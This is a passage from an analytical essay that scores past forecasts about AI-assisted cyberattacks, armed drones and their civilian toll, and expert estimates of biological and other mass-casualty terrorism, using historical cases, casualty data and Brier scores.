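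Neither side of the old debate quite predicted AI-assisted attacks, and none of these writers expected software to do the searching and learning that an attack requires. The 1997 commission was nearly right about access to tools, writing that the resources for an attack had moved "from the arcane to the commonplace" and that libraries of hacking tools made the task easier. But it worried mainly about a national crisis, and so far the AI-assisted attacks look more like ordinary break-ins in much larger numbers. Smith thought outsiders would achieve little because they knew too little about the systems they entered, but a program that tests every possibility in minutes weakens that argument. His advice to spend less time on frightening scenarios and more on basic security has held up better, and is close to what the NCSC now recommends.

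The NCSC's current forecasts improve on the old ones by separating intent from capability. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) rates AI as unlikely to change what attackers want but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" for a probability of roughly 80 to 90 percent, so readers know how sure the analysts are.

In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* also predicted AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Anyone scoring this forecast should decide now what counts as an attack. If an attempted hack of a water company is enough, the forecast is very likely to come true, since the FBI says that attackers are already targeting such sectors worldwide. If homes must lose power or water for days, the forecast repeats the warning of the 1990s but adds a deadline, so anyone can check it at the end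 of 2028.

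## Predictions about drones

A drone is an aircraft that flies without a crew on board. Unlike a hacking tool, which anyone can copy, each drone has to be built or bought. The early debate about armed drones concerned two expensive American models, the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. Both can watch a place for many hours while their crews sit thousands of miles away. American officials promised that such aircraft would kill fewer civilians, while critics warned that they would make it too easy to choose force. Other analysts considered whether terrorists might build drones from hobby parts, or whether armed drones would spread quickly and change wars between states.

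### The promise of fewer civilian deaths

A drone crew is in no danger, so it can wait for bystanders to leave before it fires. Officials called drone strikes "surgical" (Lewis and Vavrichek, *Rethinking the Drone War*, 2016). In June 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that there had not been "a single collateral death" in almost a year. In May 2013 Obama said, "Conventional air power or missiles are far less precise than drones", according to Truthdig's *Drones Far Deadlier to Civilians Than Conventional Aircraft*.

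Officials were telling the public what to expect from future strikes, but they made these statements years after the strikes began, so the statements were not forecasts about an untried weapon. Brennan's claim was almost certainly false when he made it. Three months earlier, a strike on a meeting of tribal elders at Datta Khel, in Pakistan, had killed about 40 people, by most accounts nearly all civilians.

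Larry Lewis, co-author of the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study*, compared drones with manned aircraft using classified records of air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties, according to Law in Action's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes*. Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones* confirms that Lewis repeated the figure in a 2014 report for CNA. Only a summary of the original study is public, so outsiders cannot check the counts.

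In *Playing a blinder*, a post by the geographer Derek Gregory on Geographical Imaginations, Lewis explains that the figure refers to the chance that a single use of force harms any civilians. When a strike did harm civilians, the average number of casualties was about the same for drones and manned aircraft. If manned aircraft attacked 1,000 times and drones 100 times, and each harmed civilians in 10 attacks, drones would be ten times as likely to harm civilians in each attack, but total civilian casualties would be about the same. Lewis adds that the rate came from one period in Afghanistan and might not recur elsewhere.

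This evidence is better than most because both groups of strikes took place in the same war. It still doesn't compare the two types of aircraft fairly, since commanders may have given drones harder targets. Lewis and his co-author Sarah Holewinski partly blamed the limited training that drone crews and analysts received in avoiding civilian harm, which the military could correct without changing the aircraft.

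Some strikes do not fit neatly into either the drone or the manned category. In February 2010 a Predator crew followed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, and people watching the video mistook the passengers for fighters. Two helicopters then attacked and killed between 15 and 21 civilians. A statistician would record this as a manned strike, although the mistake began when people misread a drone's video.

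### Comparisons between different wars

In 2016, the Council on Foreign Relations published a much larger ratio, an estimate that a drone strike was roughly thirty times as likely to kill a civilian as a strike by a manned aircraft. *The Precision of Drones*, a critique by Barela and Plaw (2016), discusses a version by Micah Zenko and Amelia Wolf that put the ratio at 35 by comparing drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia with manned strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan.

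Part of the gap arose because Zenko and Wolf counted individual bombs and missiles for manned aircraft but whole strikes for drones, which often fire several missiles at once. In Iraq and Syria, the coalition had dropped 44,402 bombs and missiles in 12,896 strikes, or about 3.4 per strike. If that figure holds for the whole comparison, correcting for it lowers the ratio from 35 to about 10. Zenko and Wolf also averaged an independent estimate of 1,118 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria with the Pentagon's figure of 35, which nearly halved the toll from manned aircraft. Using only the independent estimate also lowers the ratio, to about five.

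The remaining gap may reflect the targets. Militants in Pakistan and Yemen lived among civilians, whereas ISIS also held front lines and massed its fighters. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | On houses | On trenches |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 10 | 1 |
| Manned aircraft | 20 | 2 |

In this example, a drone strike kills half as many civilians as a manned strike on the same type of target. But if 90 percent of drone strikes hit houses and 90 percent of manned strikes hit trenches, drones will kill about 9 civilians per 100 strikes and manned aircraft about 4. Someone who saw only these totals would conclude that drones were more than twice as dangerous to civilians.

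The records also mix drone strikes with strikes by other weapons. The US government acknowledged between 64 and 116 civilian deaths from 473 strikes outside war zones between 2009 and 2015, while one independent count gave at least 325. In 2009, American cruise missiles carrying cluster munitions killed as many as 41 civilians in Yemen. If the official count includes them, those 41 deaths would be almost two-thirds of the government's minimum. Obama's claim in April 2016 that drone operations had far lower casualty rates than "conventional war" likewise compared different wars. When Barela and Plaw compared only strikes since August 2014, drones looked more precise, but they concluded that the data were too poor to settle the question.

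### Pakistan before and after stricter rules

Comparing different periods of the same campaign avoids some of these problems. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which compiled news reports of American strikes in Pakistan, found that each strike killed more than three civilians on average under President Bush and fewer than one under President Obama. It did not confirm any civilian deaths there in 2013 or 2014.

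*Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) attributes much of the fall to a new rule. Under Bush, officials could approve a strike with "reasonable certainty" about the target and accept some civilian deaths. Obama announced in May 2013 that they would need "near certainty" that no civilian would be hurt. Interviews with former officials suggested that the government had adopted this standard about two years earlier, so the paper compares casualties just before and just after that point. This method, regression discontinuity, assumes that everything else changed gradually. The paper estimates that the rule prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, and 320 in all based on a simulation of what would have happened without it.

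The fall is real, but the rule may not have caused all of it. In 2011 relations with Pakistan collapsed after American forces killed Osama bin Laden there, and the CIA carried out far fewer strikes. Barela and Plaw also report that the 2013 policy never formally applied to parts of Pakistan. However, Raman's team found about two fewer casualties per strike, which fewer strikes alone cannot explain.

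The aircraft did not change much in those years. In 2013, civilian deaths from drones fell to about zero in Pakistan but reportedly rose steeply in Afghanistan. This contrast supports Lewis's view that a drone's precision protects civilians only when the people using it have good intelligence, careful procedures and a reason to hold fire.

### Whether remote war makes force easier to choose

In *Wired for War* (2009), the political scientist P. W. Singer worried that leaders would use force too readily if they didn't have to risk pilots. A year later Philip Alston, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, warned that crews who fought through screens might develop a "Playstation" mentality to killing, but neither he nor Singer gave a probability.

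Obama authorised drone strikes outside declared war zones at ten times Bush's rate, according to Raman and colleagues, and later said that the "machinery of it started becoming too easy". This is strong testimony because he made the choice himself. But the United States also owned many more drones by then, and having the aircraft did not determine the policy. In 2009, while the CIA was increasing its strikes in Pakistan, General Stanley McChrystal was restricting air strikes across the border in Afghanistan.

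Experiments can separate the effect of the weapon from the effect of the circumstances in which it is used. In surveys by James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke (2015), Americans were more willing to support an attack by drones than one that put ground troops at risk. Because public opinion is only one influence on a president, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran war games with national security professionals. The participants were more willing to send drones than manned aircraft, as Singer would expect, but they also retaliated less when an opponent shot down a drone. Similarly, after Iran destroyed an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, explaining that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Drones may therefore make the first use of force more likely and a larger war less likely. Singer's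 warning covered only the first effect.

The evidence does not show that drone operators are simply detached from combat. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 American drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. The drone pilots had a higher rate of mental health problems, with 25.0 cases per 1,000 person-years against 15.9, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for age, experience and medical history. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3 percent reported symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder.

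These rates may be too low, because pilots who report a mental illness can lose permission to fly. Some of the stress also comes from night shifts and long hours rather than from killing. Medical records cannot show whether distance makes the decision to fire easier, because a person may find it easy to fire and suffer for it later. But they show that many operators are not indifferent, which is enough to reject the strongest version of Alston's warning.

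### Terrorists and hobby aircraft

Eugene Miasnikov, a Russian arms-control researcher, studied much smaller aircraft. In *Threat of Terrorism Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2005), he argued that a terrorist group could build a drone from model-aircraft parts and guide it by satellite navigation. The drone could take off from almost anywhere, fly over fences and guards, and pass beneath air defences designed for larger targets. He was especially worried that a group would use one to spread a chemical or biological agent over a city.

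*Evaluating Novel Threats to the Homeland* (2008), by Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND, was more reassuring. The study, written for the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, found that a drone or cruise missile would usually give an attacker very little that a car bomb or mortar would not. It therefore called these weapons a "niche threat" that few groups would adopt widely, though it allowed for exceptions, including attacks over a guarded perimeter and repeated attacks.

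ISIS showed that small drones could play a large role in combat. In October 2016, one of its drones exploded in northern Iraq while Kurdish soldiers were examining it, killing two. During the battle for Mosul that winter, ISIS dropped grenades from small commercial quadcopters. General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, recalled a day when some 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. Although American jets controlled the sky, for a time the troops on the ground had only small arms to use against the drones.

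Other groups later used drones in attacks too. In January 2018 thirteen home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Hamas used drones to bomb Israeli observation posts at the start of its October 2023 attack. In the same week, drones struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, killing at least 89 people by the government's count. Nobody claimed responsibility. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan.

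Miasnikov was right about the parts, the navigation and the weak defences, but so far wrong about the payload, since no group is known to have killed a crowd with poison or germs from a drone. RAND's narrower forecast about the American homeland was more accurate than its general judgement, because no terrorist drone attack had killed anyone in the United States by the end of 2025. RAND's exceptions also describe Mosul fairly well. Its comparison of drones with other weapons was reasonable at 2008 prices, but it needed repeating once the smartphone industry had made cameras, batteries and motion sensors far cheaper and a buyer could get a stable flying camera for about $1,000.

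### Drones in wars between states

By 2014, many commentators expected armed drones to spread quickly and make wars between states more likely. The drones did spread. Horowitz, Fuhrmann and Joshua Schwartz later counted three countries with armed drones in 2010 and another 18 that obtained them between 2011 and 2019, many by buying them from China.

Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann had challenged the rest of the prediction in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016). They considered six uses of drones, from counterterrorism to domestic repression, and judged that "current-generation" drones were unlikely to greatly affect wars between states. These drones were slow and could not defend themselves, so an enemy with good air defences would shoot them down.

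Four years later Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh for 44 days and won. It used Turkish TB2 drones, which carry small guided missiles, and Israeli drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it. It also flew old biplanes without pilots to make Armenian air-defence crews reveal their positions. Analysts using photographs and videos counted more than 200 Armenian tanks destroyed or captured, many of them hit by drones. The TB2 had fired missiles in trials by the end of 2015, so the forecast can't be defended on the grounds that it covered only "current-generation" drones. Armenia's air defences were mostly old, however, and Azerbaijani infantry still had to take the decisive town of Shusha on foot.

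Ukraine's experience with the TB2 was closer to the forecast. The drones destroyed Russian vehicles and air-defence launchers in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, but became much less useful once Russia organised its defences. By then both armies were turning to cheap quadcopters. Later they turned to first-person-view (FPV) drones, which carry a small explosive charge and send live video to the pilot's goggles. An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars, so an army can lose most of them and still destroy equipment worth more than the drones it lost. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

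Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann correctly predicted that air defences would stop large, slow drones, but they underestimated how important drones would be in a war between states. Their argument depended on each drone being valuable enough for its loss to matter.

### Civilians near the Ukrainian front

Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians in Ukraine and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Most of this harm came late in the period. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* (2025) reports a surge in late 2023 and early 2024, and a sudden doubling in July 2024. The numbers have since grown much larger:

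| Period | Killed by short-range drones | Injured | Share of all civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | 11 percent |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 | 23 percent |
| January–June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 | 30 percent |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 | 25 percent |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 18 percent |

The annual counts come from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026), and the counts for the first half of 2026 come from Farge's *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026). Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) reports 111 deaths in July, a record month. That is nearly as many as the highest official American figure for civilians killed in seven years of strikes outside war zones.

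Heavier fighting explains only part of the increase. Between 2024 and 2025 civilian casualties from all weapons rose by 31 percent, but those from short-range drones rose by 120 percent. Long-range missiles and drones still caused most casualties (55 percent) in October 2026, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). The mission thinks a local ceasefire may partly explain why Kherson, one of the regions that suffered most from drones, had fewer casualties that month. UN monitors count only the cases they can verify, and they have little access to territory under Russian control, so the true numbers are probably higher.

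The promise that precise remote weapons would spare civilians depended on operators wanting to spare them. American officials had described the operator's view of the target as a safeguard, and an FPV pilot has more or less that view until the moment of impact. Yet people near the front told UN monitors that drones tracked them while they gardened, walked their dogs or cycled to the shops, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN signals major rise in Ukraine-Russia war civilian deaths, injuries*. Russia and Ukraine both deny targeting civilians, but in May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with drones in the Kherson region, and that these killings were crimes against humanity.

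### Which aircraft the assessors watched

The table scores the American officials of 2011–2016, the critics Singer and Alston, Miasnikov, and the forecast by Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann.

| Question | Officials: fewer civilian deaths | Critics: easier force, detached operators | Miasnikov: terrorists with cheap drones | Horowitz and colleagues: little effect on wars between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
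| Kind of harm | Right: deaths of bystanders | Partly right: more strikes, but distressed operators | Partly right: explosives, not poison | Wrong: drones became a main weapon |
| Cause | Partly right: watching helped when rules were strict | Partly right: low risk, but also policy | Right | Partly right: defences stopped large drones only |
| Size or probability | Wrong for Brennan's zero, otherwise unsettled | Not addressed | Not addressed | Wrong: the effect was large |
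| Timing | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Wrong: large effects within four years |
| Conditions of use | Partly right: Pakistan later, but not Ukraine | Right: strikes far from declared wars | Partly right: mostly battlefields, not cities | Wrong: cheap drones in huge numbers |
| Did anyone act on it? | Right: the United States relied on drones | Partly right: stricter rules, after many strikes | Partly right: mostly after Mosul | Not checkable |

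Officials and their critics spent most of a decade arguing about the Predator and Reaper. That focus was right for the harm those aircraft did in Pakistan and Yemen, but wrong for the wars that followed, where cheap drones mattered. Singer's argument about low risk applies to cheap drones too, but the proposed remedies, such as limits on exports of large armed drones and rules for presidential approval, could do little about a quadcopter bought in a shop.

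Miasnikov foresaw the cheap drones eleven years before Mosul, but only as terrorist weapons. T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine officer, came closest to predicting their use by armies. He argued in *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses* (January 2016) that small, smart and cheap weapons, including drones, would let weaker states and armed groups challenge forces built around a few costly machines. He was writing in the same year as Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, and about much the same technology, so it was possible to foresee what happened later. But these two successes were picked out afterwards, so they do not show that people who warn about cheap weapons are usually right.

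O'Hanlon blamed his mistake about robotics on having studied technologies one at a time, and that explanation fits most of these cases. A cheap armed drone combines a toy aircraft, a phone's sensors, a video link and a grenade, none of which would appear on a list of military aircraft. A count of civilian drones would have been more informative. By the end of 2016, more than 600,000 people had registered as drone owners with the US Federal Aviation Administration, while the US Air Force had only a few hundred Predators and Reapers.

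## Expert estimates of biological and other mass-casualty attacks

Miasnikov worried that terrorists would use a drone to spread poison or germs over a city, but he gave no probability. Also in 2005, the American senator Richard Lugar published numerical estimates, obtained by expert elicitation, of the risk of nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. Such attacks are a hard test of expert elicitation because even specialists have very few past cases to learn from.

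### The Lugar survey

Lugar chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. With his colleague Sam Nunn he had created a programme to secure and destroy weapons left over from the Soviet Union. In late 2004 and early 2005 he sent questionnaires to 132 experts whose opinions he valued, and 85 replied, including former defence secretaries and a former CIA director. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reported these probabilities for the next ten years:

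| Event | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| An attack with a nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world | 29.2 percent | 20 percent |
| A major biological terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 32.6 percent | 20 percent |
| A major chemical terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 30.5 percent | 15 percent |
| A terrorist dirty bomb that affects a major portion of a city | 39.8 percent | 40 percent |

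A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Most of the means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Four respondents were certain of a nuclear attack within ten years and three of a chemical one, while another three put the chemical risk at zero.

Lugar warned readers that his survey was not a scientific poll. A man who had worked on it told Booker, Baxter and Scouras, who re-examined the survey in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), that Lugar intended it as a "hearing" of experts he and his staff knew. Lugar wanted to draw attention to the spread of weapons, and his respondents shared his concern. Of those who answered, 79 percent thought their country spent too little on preventing it, and none thought it spent too much.

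### Scoring the survey in 2015

By 2015 nobody had set off a nuclear weapon in an attack, killed large numbers of people with a biological weapon, or contaminated a major part of a city with a dirty bomb. The record on chemical weapons is less clear. On August 21, 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The United States and its allies blamed the Syrian government, which denied responsibility.

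Lugar asked about a "chemical weapons terrorist attack", so an attack by a government's army does not count under the original wording. The best argument for counting it is that Lugar's summary described an attack "against a city or other target somewhere in the world" without mentioning terrorists. Some respondents may have read the question as loosely.

In two cases where armed groups used chemical weapons, the chemicals are not reported to have killed many people. *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) reports that Iraqi insurgents put chlorine in truck bombs until 2007, but the gas was ineffective. The Islamic State used mustard agent in 2015, with no reported deaths.

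These are the Brier scores of the mean estimates:

| Attack | Ghouta does not count | Ghouta counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Biological | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| Chemical | 0.093 | 0.483 |
| Radiological | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.21 |

With or without Ghouta, the experts did better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50 percent would have scored. But 50 percent is a poor guess for events that almost never happen. A constant forecast of 10 percent would have scored 0.01 without Ghouta and 0.21 with it, so the experts at best tied with that forecast.

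The table also makes the individual experts look more accurate than they were, because averaging their estimates before scoring them hides the large errors from extreme answers. If one expert says 0 percent and another says 60, their average of 30 percent scores 0.09 when no attack comes. Their own scores are 0 and 0.36, which average 0.18.

One decade without an attack is only weak evidence that the estimates were too high. If the four means were right and the risks independent, the probability of no attack was about 20 percent, compared with about 81 percent if each risk had been 5 percent. Michael Krepon, one of the 85 respondents, joked in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009) that the coming year would have to be gruesome for the group's five-year estimates to be valid. This was too harsh, because the five-year medians were between 10 and 25 percent, and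 at those odds five years without an attack was slightly more likely than not.

A longer record provides stronger evidence about the estimates. Writing nearly two decades after the survey, Booker and colleagues found that none of the attacks had happened. If the experts' rates had applied to a second decade, the chance of two decades without any of these attacks would have been about 4 percent. The experts did not forecast those later years, but anyone who kept using their figures should have lowered them.

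The experts in the survey also estimated how many more countries would have nuclear weapons within ten years, and their median answer was four. Only North Korea could count as a new nuclear state. It first tested a bomb in 2006, but it had already claimed to have one when Lugar published the results. The experts therefore overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, which governments can observe much better than a terrorist plot.

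### Where the 70 percent came from

Lugar also wrote that the combined risk of some such attack was as high as 50 percent over five years and 70 percent over ten. He did not show a calculation. The simplest method is to multiply the chances that each attack does not happen. With the ten-year means this gives

1 − (0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602) ≈ 0.80

which is higher than Lugar's figure. With the medians the answer is 67 percent for ten years and 48 percent for five, so he may have used those and rounded up.

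As Lugar cautioned, the four risks are not independent, so they cannot be properly combined by multiplication. A group that can obtain one kind of weapon may be more likely to obtain another. If the four attacks always occurred together, the combined risk would be no greater than the largest single risk, about 40 percent. The survey is therefore consistent with a combined risk anywhere from 40 to 80 percent if the risks tend to rise together. Lugar had not asked the experts how closely the risks were linked.

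Most people who quoted the results left out his cautions. In an appendix to the same study, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) list a news report whose headline wrongly gave the 70 percent as the chance of "a nuclear terrorist act", and an academic paper that described the worldwide nuclear estimate as the risk to the United States alone.

### The 2008 commission

In December 2008, the WMD Commission's *World at Risk* opened with the bolder forecast that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted decisively and with great urgency. The commission, which Congress had set up and the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent led, thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

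The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the commission's report ran to more than 100 pages but never explained how it reached this probability, except by saying that it had talked to many experts. One commissioner, Graham Allison, had made similar forecasts before. In 1995 he expected nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade ended, and in 2004 he thought a nuclear attack on America was more likely than not in the next ten years. Allison had also been one of Lugar's 85 respondents, so the commission's forecast and Lugar's survey were not fully independent.

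Another commissioner, Henry Sokolski, criticised the forecast and wrote an "additional view" that questioned its emphasis on terrorists. He wanted more attention paid to exports of nuclear technology. He explained in the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* that the forecast depended on a government estimate in which the attack might be a single letter bomb that killed one or several people. Graham had noted a few weeks earlier that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people but also cost billions of dollars. His point about cost is fair, but few people who read "weapon of mass destruction" would have pictured a letter. Despite Sokolski's objections, the WMD Commission (2010) called its assessment unanimous.

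*Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism* (Mauroni, 2014) reports that no terrorist had carried out such an attack by the deadline. Mauroni, who directed an Air Force centre on these weapons, excluded the FBI's much broader definition, which includes ordinary explosives. The exclusion affects the result because prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber of 2013 with using a weapon of mass destruction, a pressure-cooker bomb. The commission could claim success under the broader definition, but the bombing was not the kind of danger it had described.

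The forecast also applied only if the world failed to act decisively. In 2010 the commission was still calling for an urgent expansion of work on vaccines and other countermeasures, according to its critics at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so by the commission's own standards the world had probably not done enough. If the condition is ignored and the forecast is scored as a miss, a probability above 50 percent gives a Brier score above 0.25.

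Readers also treated the forecast as more certain than it was. Two months after its release, D'Agostino and Martin (2009) called it a "fact" in *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*.

### The 2015 Delphi study

In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza viruses more dangerous, pending an analysis of risks and benefits. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) argued in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* that judging the security risk of such research first required estimating how likely a biological attack was. They ran a Delphi study with 59 experts from government, universities and industry.

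The experts estimated the chance of a biological attack within ten years that would affect at least 100 people. Their answers ranged from 1 to 100 percent, with a mean of 57.5 percent, according to the Ars Technica account reprinted in *Risk* (2015). Participants trained in biology gave lower estimates than the others. Baby boomers were more likely than younger participants to give high estimates, which suggests that the answers partly reflected people's outlook, since a participant's age has no bearing on the chance of an attack.

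The ten years ended in August 2025 without any known attack of that size. The mean estimate scores 0.33, which is worse than an estimate of 50 percent would score. The expert who said 1 percent scores 0.0001, and anyone who said 100 percent scores 1, the worst possible score.

The experts were estimating the likelihood of a less severe attack than Lugar's respondents were, which may explain part of the higher mean. An attack could "affect" 100 people without killing any. In 1984 the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars, which made about 750 people ill but killed no one. That attack would meet the 2015 threshold but not Lugar's.

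Gary Ackerman, a co-author of the Delphi study, had led an earlier elicitation for *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Johns and colleagues, 2014), in which experts estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, checked these estimates by adding up the probabilities for all the groups to get the expected number of attacks. This was 1.23 using the experts' low estimates, 2.75 using their midpoints and 5.4 using their high estimates. Apparently one attack took place.

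Clancy concedes that this is little evidence. If attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no more than one attack is about 65 percent under the low estimates, 24 percent under the midpoints and 3 percent under the high ones, so the outcome is strong evidence against only the high estimates. But this check has an advantage over the others, because the experts were forecasting attacks of any size, and small attacks happen often enough to be tallied.

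### Leitenberg's criticism

Milton Leitenberg, an American specialist in biological weapons, thinks that many official assessments estimated what an attack would do when they should have examined whether anyone was able and willing to carry it out. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg, 2009) calls the first a vulnerability assessment and the second a threat assessment. In 2008, a homeland security official showed Congress a model of an attack on Providence, Rhode Island, to illustrate the current threat, but the model described what Kaplan and Garrick call a hazard.

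The same department ranked 28 biological agents with a computer model that multiplied the likelihood of each attack by its consequences. The model covered more than a million combinations of variables, but the likelihoods came from the judgement of a few dozen experts. Leitenberg suspects that these experts had almost no intelligence to work from, because few if any terrorist groups were running biological programmes. He also objects that government studies of how germs would spread varied the wind and temperature but assumed that the attacker had a high-quality weapon.

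The foreword to Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) says the federal government spent almost $30 billion in four years to counter the expected threat, on the basis of virtually no threat analysis. In January 2005, Senate Majority Leader William Frist called a biological attack "inevitable" within the next ten years. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* also criticises officials for presenting bioterrorism as imminent without analysing who the terrorists might be.

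His main evidence is the record of groups that tried. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, spent several years in the early 1990s trying to make biological weapons. It never obtained a strain that could cause disease, its staff lacked the skills, and its attempts killed nobody. The cult did make sarin, and in March 1995 it released some in the Tokyo subway, killing about a dozen people. Its leader had hoped to start a war between the United States and Japan. Al-Qaeda's biological project in Afghanistan failed at an even earlier stage, before American forces overran the country in late 2001.

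Al-Qaeda's project also suggests that a warning can increase a danger, the opposite of the prevention effect. In 1999 its second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them". A single message is weak evidence, though, and any interest the warnings aroused did not give al-Qaeda the ability to make a weapon.

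Later counts support Leitenberg's view that most plots fall short. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives figures from a database of plots by groups and individuals:

| | Plots | Led to use | Caused 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 | 11 |
| Biological | 89 | 23 | 0 |

None of the 89 biological plots counted led to a large attack. If future plotters resemble past ones, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate of large attacks is below about 3.3 percent per plot. The count evidently omits the Rajneeshees, who would have passed the threshold, so it is incomplete.

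Leitenberg's argument has the same weakness. It relies on only two cases, Aum and al-Qaeda, and a group with better scientists might succeed where they failed. The Islamic State became the first armed group in about 22 years to make a chemical warfare agent, helped by its money and its control of Mosul. The results were poor, but few assessors in 2005 would have expected a terrorist group to control a large city.

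### The anthrax letters

The 2001 anthrax letters are the strongest evidence that somebody could make a dangerous biological weapon. That September and October, an unknown sender mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died.

In August 2008 the FBI announced that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked for 27 years at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. Ivins had killed himself the month before, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Research Council panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. The FBI also relied on other evidence, and Leitenberg accepts the FBI's conclusion.

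Most assessors expected an attack by a foreign group that would have to obtain the germs and learn to handle them. If the FBI was right, they were wrong, because the attacker already had the germs, the training and a government laboratory. Leitenberg therefore thinks that the letters reveal little about what terrorist groups could do. They are more useful as evidence about insiders, whom the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, writing in CTC Sentinel (2022), considers the source of the most significant new risks.

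Spending on biodefence in response to the letters may have increased this risk, because it paid for more laboratories and gave more people access to dangerous germs. Whatever the faults of its forecast, the 2008 commission deserves some credit for recommending tighter security in American laboratories and federal registration of all those that handle dangerous germs.

### Preparing for an attack that may not come

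Defenders of the warnings reply that a government should prepare for a catastrophe even if it is unlikely. *Countering Bioterrorism* (2007), from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, accepts that many terrorist groups may not want to cause mass casualties, but considers it prudent to plan as if one will acquire biological weapons and use them. *A Policymaker's Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It* (Danzig, 2009) adds that a society will still be vulnerable after any particular group is gone. A government that waits for a capable enemy to appear may not have time to develop a vaccine.

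This is a good argument for some preparation, but the right amount depends on the probability of an attack. Suppose that an attack would kill 100,000 people and that a stockpile of medicine would save half of them. If the chance of an attack in the next decade is 1 percent, the stockpile saves 500 lives on average. If it is 30 percent, the stockpile saves 15,000. Leitenberg wrote that influenza killed about 36,000 Americans in an average year, and he would have spent much of the money on influenza vaccine factories. Covid-19, whether it began naturally or with a laboratory escape, later killed millions of people, and no known biological attack killed nearly as many. Measures that work against both natural outbreaks and attacks are easier to justify because the case for them does not depend on the disputed probability.

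Defences may also have prevented attacks. Terrorists who expect their target to have vaccines may choose another weapon. The invasion of Afghanistan ended al-Qaeda's project there. By Lugar's count, his programme with Nunn had helped to destroy 6,624 nuclear warheads by 2005, so those warheads can no longer be stolen.

This prevention effect probably explains only part of why the predicted attacks did not happen. Aum failed in the early 1990s, before the large increase in spending, for reasons unrelated to vaccines. The forecasts also covered the whole world, whereas the American stockpiles mainly protected Americans, and terrorists did not carry out a mass-casualty biological attack in less protected countries either. Mauroni likewise doubts that government policy explains the lack of attacks, and suggests that the groups may never have been very interested or capable.

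### How to read disagreement among experts

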